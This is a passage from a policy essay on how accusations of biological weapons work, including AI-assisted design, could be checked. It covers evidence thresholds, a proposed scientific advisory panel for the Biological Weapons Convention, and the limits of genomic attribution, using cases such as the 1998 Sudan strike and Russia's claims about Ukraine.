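The 1998 bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan shows why a threshold is useful. The United States relied partly on a soil sample taken near the plant. CEPA cites this as a mistaken suspicion about biological weapons, although American officials spoke at the time of an ingredient for nerve gas. Requiring a second laboratory to confirm any sample would at least have slowed the decision to bomb, and it would also have helped in the yellow rain case.

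A threshold requires the accused to reveal almost no secrets, but it can protect the guilty. Suppose a strict standard led the careful accuser to charge 1% of the innocent instead of 3%, and 30% of violators instead of 60%. About 61% of its charges would be true, up from 51%, but 350 of the 500 violators would escape any charge, up from 200. Violators can also learn from a published standard which evidence to destroy. It would be wiser to use a high threshold for public condemnation and a low one for private questions, perhaps through the new Chinese-American channel for AI incidents.

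A permanent panel of scientists could examine an accusation before diplomats argued about it. InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a trial of a less ambitious body, which would only advise the convention's members. In February 2024, scientists from all five of the UN's regional groups met in Trieste and simulated a meeting of that body, with AI as the subject. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) also proposes a body to give members scientific support on AI, as well as an official contact point in each country for technical questions. Its supporters include institutions in three rival powers: Johns Hopkins University's health security centre in the United States, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre in China and St Petersburg State University in Russia.

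These proposals are for a panel that gives general scientific advice. Judging accusations would be much more contentious. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that members have discussed stronger transparency and compliance procedures without reaching consensus. A panel that needed consensus would be useless in a dispute between two of the countries that supplied its experts, so it would have to be free to publish a majority opinion and any dissent.

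The panel could start with the accuser's documents, checking the quotations and figures and testing whether an AI model could do what the accuser said. None of this would require the accused to reveal anything. These checks would have exposed many of the weaknesses in Russia's papers on Ukraine, though they could not have shown that no hidden programme existed. The panel would need to ask for the accused's own records only if the charge still seemed credible after these checks, and members from rival countries would then learn something from those records.

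Attribution means working out where a biological agent came from and who made it. Scientists can compare a germ's genome with those of known strains, or look for signs of engineering. FAS argues that better attribution tools and better verification would leave less room for disinformation.

They would help most when there is a sample, as there was of the insects in Cuba. Giordano mentions a more recent case, in which European governments reported that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs. They could name the substance because there was a sample to test. A charge that a government has used AI to design a weapon may involve no germ, victim or outbreak, leaving nothing to compare. Logs of how people used a model can provide only part of the missing evidence.

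Attribution also needs good reference collections. To rule out a laboratory as the source of a germ, investigators need the genomes of the strains it keeps. A government that supplied them would be telling rivals which strains its laboratories hold, and an accuser could treat that inventory as evidence of a violation, as Russia did with the one from Odesa.
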